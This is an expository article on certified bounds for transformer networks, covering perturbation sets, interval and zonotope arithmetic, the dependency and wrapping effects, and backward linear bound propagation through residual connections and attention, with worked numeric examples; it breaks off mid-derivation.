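# Certified bounds on activations and output sensitivity in transformer networks

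## What is a certified bound, and what must be bounded in a transformer?

A neural network turns an input into an output, producing many intermediate numbers called activations. A certified bound is a limit on an activation or an output, together with a proof that the limit holds for every input in a stated set, including the infinitely many that no test will cover. Researchers first worked out such bounds for image classifiers and other fairly simple networks. Since 2020 they have extended them to the transformer, the architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced and that today's language models use.

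### Perturbation sets, bounds and radii

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector of numbers for each one, its embedding. The set of inputs for which a bound is claimed, the perturbation set, is usually everything close to one given input. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced the first certification method for transformers in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*. They let the embedding at each of one or two positions in a sentence move by up to a distance ε in any direction, while the rest of the sentence stays fixed. The norm defines how distance is measured. Under the ℓ∞ norm, each coordinate may change by at most ε, so the set is a box. Under the ℓ2 norm, ε limits the ordinary straight-line distance, and under the ℓ1 norm it limits the sum of the absolute changes. Researchers call all three sets balls.

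The next step is to choose a property to prove. A sentiment classifier gives a review one score for "positive" and one for "negative", and its prediction doesn't change as long as the correct label's score minus the other score stays above zero. Let δ be the smallest value of that difference in the perturbation set. Computing δ exactly is NP-hard even for simple networks, so no known method does it in reasonable time in every case. Shi and colleagues therefore compute a number that is provably no greater than δ. If that number is positive, no input in the set changes the prediction.

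A bound is *sound* if no input in the perturbation set violates it. A sound bound is *tight* if it is close to the true extreme value. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since minus one million is a sound lower bound on almost any score difference. Two figures summarize how well a method does. The *certified radius* is the largest ε for which the method proves the property around a given input, and it can be found by binary search. The *certified rate* is the share of test cases for which the method proves the property at a fixed ε. Both figures depend on the method as well as the network, so a better method gives a larger radius for the same network.

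### What a ball around an embedding covers

A certificate that a model is "robust within ε of this word" usually guarantees nothing about similar words. Nearly every point close to an image is another image, but words are discrete, so most points near a word's vector correspond to no word at all. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the gaps between tokens for BERT-tiny, a very small language model with a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. In the ℓ∞ norm, the two closest embeddings are 0.030 apart, and the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour is 0.106. The certified balls have a radius ε between 0.001 and 0.002, or 3–7% of the smallest gap, so each contains only the token at its centre.

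This kind of certificate covers changes to the vectors, such as those an attacker with access to the embeddings could make. It covers replacing one word with another only if the second word's vector lies inside the ball, and at these radii no other word's vector does.

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, start instead from a list of permitted near-synonyms for each word of a text, and seek a guarantee that covers every combination. The median film review in their data allows 10³¹ combinations and the largest allows 10²⁷¹, too many to test individually. At each position, they draw the smallest axis-aligned box that contains the vectors of all the permitted words. A proof that holds everywhere in these boxes covers every combination of substitutions. However, the boxes also contain points that match no word, and a wrong output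 at one of those points blocks the certificate even when every real substitution is safe.

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, represent whole sentences as vectors and call the mismatch between regions of that space and meanings the "embedding gap". Small balls are easy to verify but contain few or no real sentences, while larger balls that contain more are harder to verify. A region may also include sentences with a different meaning. In their example, a classifier must recognize when a user asks whether they are talking to a human. A language model rephrased one such question as a question about whether the listener enjoys conversation. If the embedding puts that sentence inside the verified region, the classifier is guaranteed to misclassify it.

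### When a proof fails

Sound bounds are often loose, so a method will regularly fail to prove things that are true. Jia and colleagues explain that their bound describes a set of outcomes that includes everything the network can produce on the permitted inputs, and perhaps more. If this set contains no error, the network makes none on those inputs, but if it does contain an error, the network may never produce it. A failure to certify therefore leaves it unknown whether the network makes an error, and is not evidence that it does.

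A method is *complete* if it can prove every true property, given enough time. Complete methods exist for some kinds of network, but in the worst case they have to check exponentially many cases. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) says that designers usually have to give up soundness, completeness, or finishing in reasonable time. Most recent tools give up completeness, and methods for transformers generally do the same.

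Showing a real fault requires a counterexample, which is an input in the perturbation set that breaks the property. Under the rules of the field's annual contest, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a tool earns 10 points for either a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. When two tools return contradictory answers, the one that reported a violation must produce the input, and the organizers run the network on it. Since 2026, that input has had to satisfy the stated constraints exactly. Earlier editions allowed a small tolerance, which in effect enlarged the set, so two opposite answers could both have counted as correct.

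Researchers usually look for counterexamples with an attack search. The most common kind, projected gradient descent, starts at a point in the perturbation set and repeatedly steps in the direction that most worsens the score, projecting the point back onto the set whenever a step leaves it. Any counterexample it finds gives an upper bound on the true radius, while a certificate gives a lower bound. Across many test cases, the share that survives the attack is an upper bound on the share that any sound method can certify.

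The gap between the two limits can be wide. Shi and colleagues searched the vocabulary for the nearest single word that flips a prediction, and compared its distance, which is an upper limit, with their certified radius. On restaurant and business reviews, with ℓ2 distance and a one-layer transformer, the certified radius averaged 0.483 and the upper limit 1.005. With three layers, the averages were 0.072 and 1.090. These averages come from only ten test sentences, but the drop in the certified radius is large. At three layers, it is about 7% of the distance at which the search found a real failure. The true radius lies somewhere between the two limits, but these figures don't show where.

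A failed attack is also inconclusive, because the search can miss a counterexample. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a handwritten eight. An attack with ten random starts of 200 steps each found no misclassification within ε = 0.1, but exhaustive search found a point in the same set that the network classifies as a two. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar check on a toy attention model small enough to try all 256 corners of the perturbation set. Their certificates agreed with the enumeration in all 24 cases, but the attack search wrongly passed one case as stable when it had a counterexample.

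### One transformer block

A transformer keeps one vector xᵢ at each token position i and sends these vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has two parts: attention, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward layer, which treats each position separately. Attention begins by multiplying every vector by three fixed matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ,  kᵢ = W_K xᵢ,  vᵢ = W_V xᵢ

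The score between positions i and j is the dot product of a query and a key, scaled by the square root of their length n:

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √n

The softmax function turns the scores for position i into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

The output is the average of the values under those weights:

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

A block runs several such calculations, called heads, side by side, multiplies each head's output by another fixed matrix and adds the results. The sum is Attn(x). In models that generate text, position i attends only to itself and to earlier positions, so the sums stop at i. The feed-forward layer is a small network of the classic kind:

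FFN(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Here ReLU(z) = max(0, z), though many models use a smoother function in its place. Layer normalization takes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the entries of one vector and rescales it, with learned vectors γ and β applied entry by entry:

LN(x) = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

In practice a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.

What remains is the order of the pieces. Each part of the block is a residual block: it computes a branch and adds the result to its own input. The original design is post-norm, which normalizes after the addition:

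y = LN(x + Attn(x)),  z = LN(y + FFN(y))

The pre-norm design normalizes only what enters the branch:

y = x + Attn(LN(x)),  z = y + FFN(LN(y))

The change was meant to make training more stable. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) traces the instability of early post-norm training to large gradients near the output. Pre-norm has since become the standard, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (Kan, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes. Some recent models, including Gemma 3, also normalize the branch's output. The placement of normalization matters considerably for bounds because in a pre-norm model, each branch adds to the residual stream, the running vector at each position, and nothing rescales it between additions. Kan and colleagues describe how large it can become.

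Older certification methods dealt with networks that only multiply varying quantities by fixed weights and pass them through simple one-variable functions. Attention differs in three places. It multiplies queries by keys to compute scores, and both vary. Softmax then divides one varying quantity by a sum of varying quantities, and the weighted average multiplies varying weights by varying values. A change to one token can also affect every position that attends to it. A certificate for the whole model needs bounds on all of these quantities in every block.

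### Interval rules and a worked example

The simplest way to get those limits is to keep a lower and an upper limit for each number and update them layer by layer. Gowal and colleagues give the rule for an affine layer, z = Wx + b. Describe each input by the centre of its range and by its half-width, the distance from the centre to either end. Then

centre of z = W · (centre of x) + b

half-width of z = |W| · (half-width of x)

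where |W| is the matrix W with all minus signs removed. The signs drop out because an input can deviate in either direction: a weight of −2 passes on as much variation as a weight of 2, and in the worst case all the contributions push the same way. For a function that never decreases, such as ReLU, the rule is to apply the function to the lower limit and to the upper limit. The whole procedure costs about as much as two ordinary runs of the network. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, adds the fact that makes it work for deep networks: a chain of sound rules is itself sound.

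Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂,  z₂ = x₁ − 2x₂

h₁ = ReLU(z₁),  h₂ = ReLU(z₂),  y = h₁ − h₂

The given input is x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1, where y = 3. Each input can change by up to ε = 0.5 within the perturbation set, and the property to prove is that y stays positive.

| Quantity | Centre | Half-width | Interval | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 3 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 |
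| z₂ | 0 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | −1.5 to 1.5 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| h₁ | 3 | 1 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 |
| h₂ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 to 1.5 | 0 to 1.5 |
| y | 2.25 | 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 | 0.5 to 4 | 1.5 to 4 |

The lower limit on y is 0.5, so the property holds throughout the set. Every row except the last is exact. In the last row, the rule combines the smallest h₁, which requires x₁ = 1.5, with the largest h₂, which requires x₁ = 2.5, because intervals do not capture the fact that both neurons depend on the same input.

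For a general ε (up to 1), the interval rule gives a lower limit of 3 − 5ε, while the true minimum is 3 − 3ε. Intervals therefore certify the property for any ε below 0.6, although it holds for any ε below 1. At ε = 0.8, the interval limit is −1 and the result is "unknown", even though y never falls below 0.6. An attack that evaluated y at x₁ = 2, x₂ = −0.1 would find y = −0.3, which puts an upper limit of 1.1 on the radius.

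### From ranges to sensitivity

Besides how large a quantity can get, people certify sensitivity, or how far an output moves per unit of change in the input. The usual measure is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change, taken either over all inputs (global) or over a region (local). An upper bound on the Lipschitz constant limits this ratio for every pair of inputs in the region.

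Sensitivity bounds generally require activation ranges first. When a query moves by one unit, the change in the score q · k depends on the key's length, so the score's sensitivity is unbounded unless the key is bounded. Linear relaxations, the straight lines that many methods substitute for a curved or bent function, also need ranges. In the example, z₂ lies between −1.5 and 1.5, and on that range the line 0.5z + 0.75 stays on or above ReLU(z). At z = 3 the line gives 2.25 while ReLU gives 3, so the line is no longer an upper bound. Shi and colleagues therefore work from the first layer to the last and build each line from ranges they have already computed. A wrong range in an early layer can invalidate the bounds in every later layer.

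The table's ranges are enough to bound the sensitivity of the small network. Since z₁ never falls below 2, the first neuron passes on changes in full. The sign of z₂ varies, so the second neuron passes on some fraction s of a change, anywhere from 0 to 1. Raising x₁ then changes y at a rate of 1 − s, which lies between 0 and 1, and raising x₂ changes it at a rate of 1 + 2s, which lies between 1 and 3. Without the range for z₁, we could not rule out that raising x₁ lowers y. If both inputs move by at most t, the ranges of the two rates imply that y moves by at most 4t. The true figure is 3t, because s is the same in both rates and they cannot reach their maxima together.

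## Why does it matter which quantities share a source?

The two hidden neurons in the worked example are *dependent* because the network computes both from the same unknowns, so one can't vary freely while the other stays fixed. Ignoring this makes the bounds looser, which is called the *dependency problem*. A transformer has many dependencies because each residual block adds two terms, x and f(x), that share a source.

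### Two small residual blocks

If a block's input is a single number x between −1 and 1 and its branch computes −0.9x, the output is x − 0.9x = 0.1x, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The interval rule bounds the two terms separately. The first ranges from −1 to 1 and the second from −0.9 to 0.9, so the rule returns −1.9 to 1.9, which is 19 times too wide. An output of −1.9 would require x to be −1 in the first term and 1 in the second.

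The next block starts from the inflated interval and inflates it again. After 12 such blocks, the interval half-width is 1.9¹², or about 2,213, while the true half-width is 0.1¹², or 10⁻¹², so the bound is sound but far too loose to be useful.

Choosing a smaller perturbation set doesn't improve the ratio of the interval bound's width to the true range's width. In *An Introduction to Affine Arithmetic*, Stolfi and de Figueiredo (2003) evaluate x(10 − x) for x between 3 and 5. Interval arithmetic gives 15 to 35, which is five times as wide as the true range of 21 to 25. For x between 3.9 and 4.1, the interval result is still five times as wide as the true range.

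Splitting the set into pieces and bounding each one separately helps, but it takes many pieces. If we cut the range of x into N equal pieces, the bound for each piece has a half-width of 2,213/N after 12 blocks, so reaching ±0.1 takes about 22,000 pieces for just one number. For a perturbation set with 100 coordinates, even cutting each coordinate in half gives about 10³⁰ pieces.

The alternative is to keep formulas instead of numbers. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, compare the two remedies on a toy steering controller for an aircraft. Its inputs are x, from 4 to 6, and y, from 1 to 5. One hidden neuron computes 2x + 3y, another computes x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. Intervals give an output range of 0 to 22, which is too wide to prove that the steering angle stays within a limit of 20. Splitting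 the input once narrows the range to 2 to 20, which is just enough to prove it. Subtracting the formulas gives x + 2y, which has the exact range of 6 to 16. In tests of their tool on small networks for collision avoidance and digit recognition, such formulas cut the error in the output bounds by about 86%.

Formulas stay exact only while the network is linear. The second example puts a ReLU in the branch:

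y = x − ReLU(x),  with x between −1 and 1

When x is between −1 and 1, x − ReLU(x) ranges over [−1, 0], because the two terms cancel for positive x and ReLU(x) is zero for negative x. Interval arithmetic subtracts the range of ReLU(x), [0, 1], from the range of x, [−1, 1], as if the two were independent, and gives the looser range [−2, 1].

Affine arithmetic, the subject of Stolfi and de Figueiredo's paper, is a compromise that represents each quantity as a centre plus a weighted sum of *noise symbols*. A noise symbol is a named unknown between −1 and 1 that stands for the same source of variation wherever it appears. Subtracting x from itself gives exactly zero, because the same symbols appear with the same weights and cancel. The half-width of a quantity's range is the sum of the absolute values of its weights. A set of vectors whose coordinates are written this way, with shared symbols,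 is a *zonotope*.

A ReLU is not a straight line, so it needs an approximation. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies between the parallel lines 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5. Albarghouthi writes it as

ReLU(x) = 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25e

where e is a fresh noise symbol, meaning one that no other quantity uses. It records where between the two lines the true value lies. Since x itself ranges from −1 to 1, it can serve as the other symbol. Then

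y = x − ReLU(x) = 0.5x − 0.25 − 0.25e

which ranges from −1 to 0.5. The lower limit is now exact, and the upper limit is half as far from the truth as the interval rule's.

The remaining slack comes from a dependency that the form leaves out. Solving for e from the ReLU gives e = 2|x| − 1, so x determines e completely, but the form treats e as free. Stolfi and de Figueiredo measure the information lost by the weight of the fresh symbol, here 0.25. Two lines with different slopes would give a tighter bound in this case. ReLU(x) is never below x and never above 0.5x + 0.5, which gives the exact range of y, from −1 to 0. Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz (2022), in *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification*, note that zonotopes can't use such a pair because their lines have to be parallel. Backward bound propagation, which carries linear bounds back towards the input,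 doesn't have this restriction.

### Forgetting is safe, inventing is not

For a given input set, a network can produce only certain combinations of values. If an analysis ignores a dependency between quantities, it includes combinations that can't occur. Adding combinations can't lower the maximum or raise the minimum, so the bounds remain sound and can only get looser. If the analysis assumes a dependency that doesn't exist, it excludes combinations that do occur, and if one of those produces the extreme value, the bound is false.

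A small mistake can cause this. Suppose a program reuses x where the ReLU's form needs the fresh symbol e. The form becomes 0.75x + 0.25, and the block's output becomes 0.25x − 0.25, with a range of −0.5 to 0. But at x = −1 the block outputs −1, which is outside that range.

| Treatment of x − ReLU(x) | Computed range | Sound? |
|---|---|---|
| True range | −1 to 0 | yes |
| Intervals, all dependency forgotten | −2 to 1 | yes |
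| Fresh symbol e, some forgotten | −1 to 0.5 | yes |
| x reused in place of e, some invented | −0.5 to 0 | no |

The false bound is the narrowest in the table, so anyone comparing methods by width alone would pick it as the best.

This fault is also hard to detect. The faulty form 0.75x + 0.25 has the same range as the correct one, −0.5 to 1, which contains every value that the ReLU takes. A test that checked each activation against its own bounds would therefore miss the fault, as would a test on x + ReLU(x), for which both forms give −1.5 to 2. The fault shows only when the shared terms partly cancel, as they do in a residual block whose branch subtracts from its input.

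According to Stolfi and de Figueiredo, forms are correct only if, at every moment, a single assignment of values between −1 and 1 to all the noise symbols makes every form equal its true value. If the ReLU's error term uses a fresh symbol e, setting e to 2|x| − 1 meets this condition for every input. If the error term reuses the symbol for x, no such assignment exists at x = −1, because the symbol would have to be −1 in the form for x and 1 in the error term.

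### How false dependencies get in

The most direct way to get a false bound is to use one symbol for two different errors. This is an easy mistake to make in a transformer, which applies the same feed-forward weights at every token position. A program that names symbols by neuron alone will give neuron 7 the same symbol at every position. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent inputs between −1 and 1, and let each position compute h = ReLU(x) − 0.5x. Both results have the form 0.25 + 0.25e, where e is the error symbol. If they share e, the computed difference h₁ − h₂ is exactly zero, although the true difference is 0.5 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. With separate symbols, the computed range is −0.5 to 0.5, which is also the true range.

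Rounding can also make a bound wrong by changing how two quantities are related. Stolfi and de Figueiredo warn against rounding the weights of noise symbols away from zero, even though rounding limits outwards is always safe in interval arithmetic. If a symbol also appears in another quantity, an error in its weight in either direction changes the computed relation between the two. In the linear block above, rounding 0.9 up to 1 would turn x − 0.9x into x − x, and the bound would be zero to zero. The correct procedure is to keep the rounded weight and add a new symbol large enough to cover the error.

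A third mistake is to bound the total error by adding in quadrature, the standard way to combine independent random errors in statistics: square them, add the squares and take the square root. If 12 blocks each add an error of at most 0.25 to the residual stream, quadrature gives about 0.87. The worst case is 3, because all 12 errors can reach their limits with the same sign. This is why the half-width of a form is a plain sum of absolute weights. Although quadrature is meant for independent errors, it gives the right maximum only if they are strongly dependent: the squares of the noise symbols must add up to at most 1, so that when one error is at its limit all the others are zero. Nothing in the network enforces this constraint, and a single badly chosen input may push every error the same way. The constraint does hold, by definition, for the input coordinates in an ℓ2 ball, where quadrature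 gives the exact half-width of a linear function.

Bounds can also fail because the computation graph is missing a path. Albarghouthi's procedure computes the bound at each node from the bounds at all the nodes that feed it. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and a block computes x + 0.9x, so the true range is −1.9 to 1.9. If a tool misses the skip connection and holds that copy of x at its central value, 0, it gives a false bound of −0.9 to 0.9. Holding a varying quantity fixed is an extreme case of inventing a dependency, and it breaks plain intervals as well as zonotopes. The same error can occur in attention, where a token's vector affects the output through queries, keys and values. A calculation that freezes the attention weights and varies only the values drops the paths through queries and keys. One that treats the standard deviation in layer normalization as a constant drops another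 path.

### Merging symbols safely

Each ReLU that may be on or off adds a noise symbol, so the forms get longer with every layer. Albarghouthi notes that practical tools limit the number of symbols by occasionally removing some. How they remove them determines whether the bound remains valid.

Suppose a tool holds two quantities,

z = e₁ + e₂,  w = e₁ − e₂

and wants to get rid of e₁ and e₂. On its own, z ranges from −2 to 2, so 2e₃ with a fresh e₃ describes it correctly. The same goes for w and 2e₄. Afterwards z − w appears to range from −4 to 4. The true difference is 2e₂, between −2 and 2, so the bound has become looser but is still sound. If the tool instead writes both quantities as 2e₃, their difference is zero and the bound is false.

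The safe rule is therefore to add up the absolute values of the weights being merged in each quantity and attach the total to a new symbol that no other quantity uses. Quantities can safely share a new symbol if their old weights are proportional. For example, if z = e₁ + 2e₂ and w = 3e₁ + 6e₂, then w is always three times z, and writing z = 3e₃ and w = 9e₃ preserves both their ranges and this relationship.

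Preserving one dependency can mean losing another. Kern and colleagues use linear formulas in the inputs and introduce a new variable for a whole intermediate neuron, rather than only for its error. If later layers use that neuron along two paths, its contributions can then cancel. But the variable replaces the neuron's formula in terms of the inputs and earlier variables, so those inputs and variables can no longer cancel with their occurrences elsewhere. Each new variable also makes the formulas longer. The method therefore introduces variables for only some neurons, favouring those with wide ranges.

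### The wrapping effect

Intervals also lose tightness when they enclose a tilted set, even if no variable is repeated. This is called the *wrapping effect*. *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov, 2005) studies guaranteed solutions of differential equations, where a program encloses the possible states in a box after every time step. In its example, a square with sides of length √2 is turned by 45°. The square has an area of 2, but the smallest upright box around it has an area of 4. Each input appears only once in the formula for each new coordinate, and the limits on each coordinate are exact, so the extra area comes from enclosing a tilted square in an upright box.

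If the next step starts from that box, its bounds have to cover the extra corners too. Neher and colleagues show that the widths then grow with the powers of |T|, where T is the matrix applied at each step and |T| contains the absolute values of its entries. These powers can grow fast even when the powers of T don't grow at all.

A linear residual block shows both effects at once. Let the block compute x + Ax, where x is a vector, and let I be the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. There are three ways to carry half-widths through L blocks:

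- with the skip connection and the branch bounded separately, multiply by (I + |A|)ᴸ;
- with the two folded into one matrix, but a new box after each block, multiply by |I + A|ᴸ;
- with no boxes until the end, multiply by |(I + A)ᴸ|.

If I + A rotates a pair of coordinates by 45°, eight blocks turn a square of half-width 1 through a full circle, so the true half-width is again 1. Bounding the folded matrix I + A at each block gives 16, while bounding x and Ax separately gives 256. Wrapping accounts for the increase from 1 to 16, and the dependency problem accounts for the further increase to 256. The block x − 0.9x acts on a single number, so no rotation can cause wrapping, and folding alone makes the bound exact.

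Noise symbols remove both losses in linear steps because they pass through the matrices without needing a box. Errors from nonlinear steps remain, as does any loss from dependencies discarded when merging symbols. Attention multiplies varying quantities by each other, and the zonotope rules for those products determine how much dependency information they preserve.

Sensitivity bounds become loose in the same two ways. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Shaikh et al., 2022) gives the example of a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always zero. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0, so the usual generalization of the derivative there is the whole interval from 0 to 1. Subtracting one such interval from the other gives slopes from −1 to 1, although the true slope is 0. The paper's example of wrapping is the length of a vector.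 In two dimensions, its possible gradients at the origin fill a disc, which interval methods replace with the square around it.

Zhou and colleagues also prove that neither loss occurs at a single point for differentiable feed-forward networks, or for almost all ReLU networks. The network that always computes zero is an exception. Over a whole region, the interval bound on the slopes can still be loose, so their algorithm has to keep splitting the region to tighten it. They class their method among those that give guarantees but don't scale.

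### What intervals can't prove for any network

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove a limit on what training networks for tight intervals can achieve. Their data set has three points on a line: −2 and 2 with negative labels, and 0 with a positive label. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a network could in principle keep each point's label at every distance below 1. They show that no feed-forward ReLU network of any depth or shape, including residual networks, lets interval analysis prove this for all three points and all those distances.

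A tiny network shows what goes wrong:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

This equals 1 − |x|, so it is positive within distance 1 of the middle point and negative within distance 1 of each outer point. For x between −r and r, interval bounds allow both ReLUs to equal r at once, although one of them is always zero. The resulting lower bound is 1 − 2r, which is positive only when r is below 0.5, so the certified radius at the middle point is 0.5, although the true radius is 1.

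According to the theorem, no other weights or layers will close the gap completely. The proof is by contradiction. If intervals could prove every label at every distance below 1, the network would be negative just outside −1 and 1 and positive just inside them. Since the network is continuous, it would be zero at both points. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a ReLU network takes the same value at two points on a line, there is a smaller interval strictly between them for which interval analysis includes that value among the possible outputs. So some interval strictly between −1 and 1 has zero in its computed output range. But that interval lies within a distance below 1 of the middle point, where we assumed intervals could prove that the output is positive.

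This argument depends on requiring certification at every distance below 1. Mirman and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, for any continuous function, some network approximates it and has interval bounds as close as one likes to the function's true range. Such a network is enough to certify the three points at any fixed radius below 1. The limit is stricter for networks with a single hidden layer. Suppose the points are spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, and the network must output exactly 1 or −1 at each point. Intervals then cannot certify a radius α for any such network if there are 2/α + 5 or more points (rounding 2/α up). For example, they cannot certify nine points at a radius of 0.5.

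Mirman and colleagues offer their results as an explanation for the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the best certified accuracy at the time was about 60%, while ordinary accuracy was above 95%. The three-point theorem supports this explanation only weakly, because benchmarks use a small fixed radius rather than every radius up to the midpoint between two examples. The gap might equally come from the difficulty of finding suitable networks by training.

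The theorem also assumes networks built from additions, multiplications by constants, and ReLUs. Mirman and colleagues say that it extends to other activation functions that are bounded and never decrease, but their definition has no products of two varying quantities, so it doesn't cover attention. And it applies only to intervals. For the network 1 − |x|, noise symbols give

ReLU(x) = 0.5x + 0.25r + 0.25r·e₁

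ReLU(−x) = −0.5x + 0.25r + 0.25r·e₂

When the two are added, the x terms cancel and the sum ranges from 0 to r, the same range as |x|. The lower limit on f is therefore 1 − r, so a zonotope certifies the middle point at every distance below 1. Around the outer points neither ReLU switches on or off, so the bounds there are exact too. Zonotopes can therefore certify all of these points for a network with two hidden neurons, which intervals can't do for any ReLU network.

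## How do linear bounds pass through attention and residual connections?

Zonotope methods carry formulas forward from the input, while backward bound propagation starts from the quantity we want to bound and works towards the input, replacing each nonlinear step with linear bounds. The backward method produced the first certificates for transformers, and in 2026 researchers were still improving how it handles attention.

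### From the output back to the input

Suppose we want a lower limit on some later quantity y, and we have already bounded it by a weighted sum of the neurons in one layer:

y ≥ a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + c

Each neuron h is a nonlinear function of a number z, and over the known range of z it lies between a lower line and an upper line. To get a lower limit on y, we replace h in the term a·h with its lower line if the coefficient a is positive, because a·h is then smallest when h is smallest, and with its upper line if a is negative. To get an upper limit on y, we swap the two choices.

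The result is a linear function of the z values. Each z is itself a weighted sum of the previous layer's neurons, so we can substitute that sum without any loss. Then we split the new coefficients by sign and repeat, until only the input x is left:

y ≥ w · x + c

The last step turns this into a number. Over all x within distance ε of the given input x₀, the smallest value of the right-hand side is

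w · x₀ + c − ε‖w‖*

where ‖w‖* is the dual norm of w. For an ℓ∞ ball, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of w's entries. For an ℓ2 ball it is the ordinary length of w, and for an ℓ1 ball it is the largest absolute entry.

The small network from the first section computes y = h₁ − h₂, and its inputs lie within 0.5 of (2, 1). The coefficient of h₁ is 1, and h₁ equals z₁ because z₁ is never below 2. The coefficient of h₂ is −1, so h₂ gets its upper line, 0.5z₂ + 0.75. Therefore

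y ≥ z₁ − 0.5z₂ − 0.75 = 0.5x₁ + 2x₂ − 0.75

The right-hand side is 2.25 at the centre, and the perturbation can lower it by at most 0.5 × (0.5 + 2) = 1.25, so y is at least 1. The interval method gave a lower bound of 0.5, and the true minimum is 1.5. For a general ε, the new bound is 3 − 4ε. The certified radius rises from 0.6 to 0.75, while the true radius is 1.

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) describes this scheme for feed-forward networks under the name CROWN. CROWN lets a neuron's upper and lower bounding lines have different slopes, which gave certified radii up to 26% larger than an earlier method that required equal slopes.

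The free slope in the ReLU lower bound also matters for attention. *Fast and Complete* (2020) distinguishes three kinds of ReLU neuron. If the input z is never positive, the output is zero, and if z is never negative, the output is z, so neither case needs an approximation. If z can have either sign, the upper bound is the line joining the ends of the curve over the range of z, but any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. Shi and colleagues take α = 0 when the range of z extends further below zero than above it, and α = 1 otherwise.

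A pair of linear bounds can also be carried forward, from the input to the output, but this is usually looser, as Shi and colleagues explain. They track the difference between the coefficients of the upper and lower bounds. Going forward, each layer multiplies that difference by |W|, the absolute values of the weights, whereas going backward multiplies it by W itself, so positive and negative contributions can cancel. The same contrast between a matrix and its absolute values made boxes grow in the wrapping effect.

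### Adding up the paths at a residual connection

Suppose the bound on some later quantity has coefficients A on the output of a residual block, y = x + f(x). Then both x and f(x) have coefficients A. Propagating the bound back through f replaces the coefficients on f(x) with coefficients B on x. The total coefficients on x are A + B, and the calculation must add them before propagating the bound further back.

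Boopathy, Weng and colleagues (2018) derived this rule for image networks in *CNN-Cert*. In their formula for one block, the skip path adds an identity matrix to the branch's coefficients. They applied it to digit classifiers with two, three and four residual blocks. Over ten test images, the certified ℓ∞ radii averaged 0.020, 0.020 and 0.017, while attacks found errors at average distances of 0.035, 0.042 and 0.068.

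For the earlier block y = x − ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1, this sum gives the exact upper bound of 0. With the line x as the lower bound on ReLU(x), the branch contributes a coefficient of −1 on x and the skip path contributes 1, so the two cancel.

When the shared quantity is the output of a nonlinear step, it matters whether the coefficients are added before or after that step is bounded. Let h = ReLU(x), again with x between −1 and 1, and let the next block compute h − 0.9h. If we add the coefficients first, h has a coefficient of 0.1, and bounding h between 0 and 0.5x + 0.5 gives the exact range, 0 to 0.1. If we send the coefficients back separately, the skip path's 1 and the branch's −0.9 have different signs, so each limit uses the upper line for one copy of h and the lower line for the other. The resulting range is −0.9 to 1, which is 19 times as wide as the exact one. Forward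 propagation gives the same loose range because it fixes the bounds on h before it reaches the subtraction.

*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) turned the rule into an algorithm for any network without loops. Until then, researchers had derived the bounds by hand for each architecture. For each node, the algorithm stores one set of coefficients and a count of the unprocessed later nodes that use its output. When one of those later nodes passes coefficients back, the algorithm adds them to the stored ones and lowers the count by one. It processes the node only when the count reaches zero. Xu and colleagues prove that the resulting bounds are sound. Overwriting the stored coefficients instead of adding to them would lose a path and produce the same kind of false bound as missing a skip connection.

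Summing at the node also lets the algorithm cover every path from the output to the input while visiting each node only once. A transformer with 12 blocks has 24 residual additions, and the backward path splits in two at each one, so there are about 17 million such paths.

The skip path in a pre-norm model passes the coefficients A back to x unchanged. In a post-norm model, the coefficients first go back through normalization, and the addition then passes the resulting coefficients to both the skip path and the sublayer.

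### Bounding a product of two varying quantities

Both factors vary in each product that attention computes, such as an entry of a query times an entry of a key. The product is a curved surface over the rectangle of the factors' possible values, so its linear bounds have to be planes rather than lines.

Four planes follow from the limits on the factors. Let q lie between l_q and u_q, and let k lie between l_k and u_k. Then q − l_q and k − l_k are both non-negative, and so is their product. Multiplying out (q − l_q)(k − l_k) ≥ 0 and rearranging gives the first lower plane. The other three come from the remaining pairs of non-negative differences:

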